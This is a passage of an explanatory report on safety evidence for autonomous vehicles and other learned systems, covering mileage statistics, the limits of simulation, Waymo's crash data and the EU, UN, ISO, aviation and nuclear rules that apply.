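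The reduction in required mileage depends almost entirely on whether the engineers can justify their prior confidence. Suppose they are already 90% confident that the car is far safer than the limit. The method assigns the other 10% to the worst case, a death rate just above the limit. At that rate, the chance of driving 69 million miles without a death is 47%, so a clean record over that distance raises the odds in favour of the claim from 9 to 1 to about 19 to 1, or 95% confidence. If the engineers start with only 50% confidence, they need 270 million miles without a death to reach 95%. The reduction also depends on a clean record, because the required mileage was prohibitive under every method when the comparison assumed 43 deaths.

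### What simulation in a twin can add

A safety case cannot count a digital twin's simulated runs as real ones. Suppose there are 10 million simulated taxi runs and 3,000 real ones, all without a violation. For causes that the twin represents correctly, the simulated runs limit the rate of violations to 0.3 in a million. Violations from causes that the twin omits can appear only in the real runs, which limit their rate to one in 1,000. The bound on the total rate is therefore still about one in 1,000, and another 10 million simulated runs would not improve it.

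Simulation is more useful for finding failures. If the simulated aircraft leaves its limit, engineers can investigate the cause and try to reproduce it on a closed runway. They can also simulate rare conditions more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. If glare affects 1% of real runs but 50% of simulated ones, each violation in glare counts as 0.02 of a violation. This gives a precise estimate from far fewer runs, provided the 1% is right and simulated glare misleads the network as real glare does.

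How much a safety case can rely on simulation therefore depends on how well engineers have validated the twin in the relevant conditions. For the humanoid robot mentioned earlier, a safety case based on the simulation would have understated the failure rate by a factor of four.

Even an accurate simulation can omit important scenarios. Waymo reports that it reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are good, but they come from crashes between human drivers, so they provide little evidence about mistakes that people rarely make, such as driving between cones into a closed lane.

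### What the Waymo fleet shows

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

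These differences are far too large to be due to chance. The last row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo increases the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. This adjustment is debatable, but without it, Waymo's injury rate would still be 74% lower than the human rate.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently reached a similar conclusion in *Rise of the machines*. They read descriptions of crashes involving driverless cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than human drivers'. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly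 50 million miles.

The two analyses differ on San Francisco. Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes there, at 90%. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the IIHS reductions as 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. The analyses count different crashes, and Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The meaning of "safer than a human driver" can therefore depend on which crashes and roads an analyst chooses.

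Rear-end crashes matter for the premise about safe responses because a car that stops when in doubt may surprise the driver behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. In Waymo's own data, front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of roughly 180 injury crashes. Neither analysis shows how many of these collisions followed unnecessary braking, but Waymo's cars were still hit from behind less often than human drivers, so cautious stops have not cancelled out the benefit.

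A safety case could use these statistics only with several restrictions. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities with no appreciable snow, so it gives no evidence about driving in snow or on the freeways where its cars entered closed lanes. It also counts only crashes in which something touched a Waymo car, so it would miss one in which a driver swerved around a stopped Waymo and hit someone else. Small samples can also mislead. In Atlanta, the reported reduction in serious-injury crashes is 100%, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes in the 8.6 million miles driven there. A fleet with the same crash rate as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

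Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is close to the 275 million in the calculation for fatal crashes. But that calculation assumes no deaths and a single version of the software, and the total combines miles from many versions. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report deaths separately.

Crash statistics also don't show whether the uncertainty estimates are accurate. A fleet could have few crashes because its cars perceive well and drive slowly, even if their uncertainty estimates were useless. Waymo uses the statistics as a check after deployment and relies on its safety case to decide whether a new release is safe enough.

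### Rules for road vehicles

In the EU, the main rules for fully automated vehicles are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which remains in force with later amendments. The original text applies to vehicles on predefined routes or in predefined areas, and to automated parking. Several of its requirements correspond to the four premises:

- The system must recognise the limits of the conditions for which its makers designed it, including fog, light and lane markings, and anticipate leaving them.
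- It must diagnose its own faults and evaluate whether it can still perform the whole driving task.
- When it reaches those limits, it must bring the vehicle to a safe stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

From 30 miles per hour, a stop at that rate takes 3.4 seconds, so a three-second warning would not be enough to complete it.

The manufacturer's documentation must include the "uncertainty of the results" of validation and a summary of how credible the testing tools are, but the performance requirements do not include a calibrated probability for each output. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data and the performance of careful human drivers. An authority then assesses the evidence, including simulation results.

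A UN forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the rules were expected to enter into force that summer. Manufacturers must show that their vehicles are at least as safe as a competent human driver, for which they may use validated simulation, and must monitor the vehicles in service. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that an authority or a designated assessor reviews the manufacturer's safety case. In a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, one of the leaders of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This is sensible for learned components, because they can pass any fixed list of tests and still fail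 on the next scene. However, it makes the result depend heavily on the reviewer's skill.

Voluntary standards give engineers more detail. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as errors that glare causes in a camera network. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then must show that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from scenarios nobody has identified. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles, from training data to monitoring in operation. UL 4600 calls for indicators that warn when a claim in the safety case no longer holds, and a count of violations outside the stated intervals could serve as one.

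### Aviation, nuclear power and the EU AI Act

The European aviation regulator EASA published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. Under this guidance, applicants have to define the conditions in which a network may operate, and they have to monitor whether its inputs stay within those conditions. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not more autonomous ones, so it would not cover an aircraft that taxied without supervision.

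Nuclear regulators have a more explicit requirement for models. Argonne National Laboratory's *AI/ML Uncertainty Quantification* states that the US licensing framework for advanced reactors requires uncertainty quantification. Engineers can run known sources of uncertainty through a digital twin, but they must first estimate unknown ones, such as the errors of a neural network inside a reactor simulation.

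The EU AI Act will require risk management, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after sale for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as managing power grids, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of products such as lifts. For cars, aircraft and industrial machinery, the requirements take effect mainly through each sector's own legislation.

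The amended Act defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. A learned runtime monitor could therefore be a safety component itself and need its own evidence. If a manufacturer lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design.
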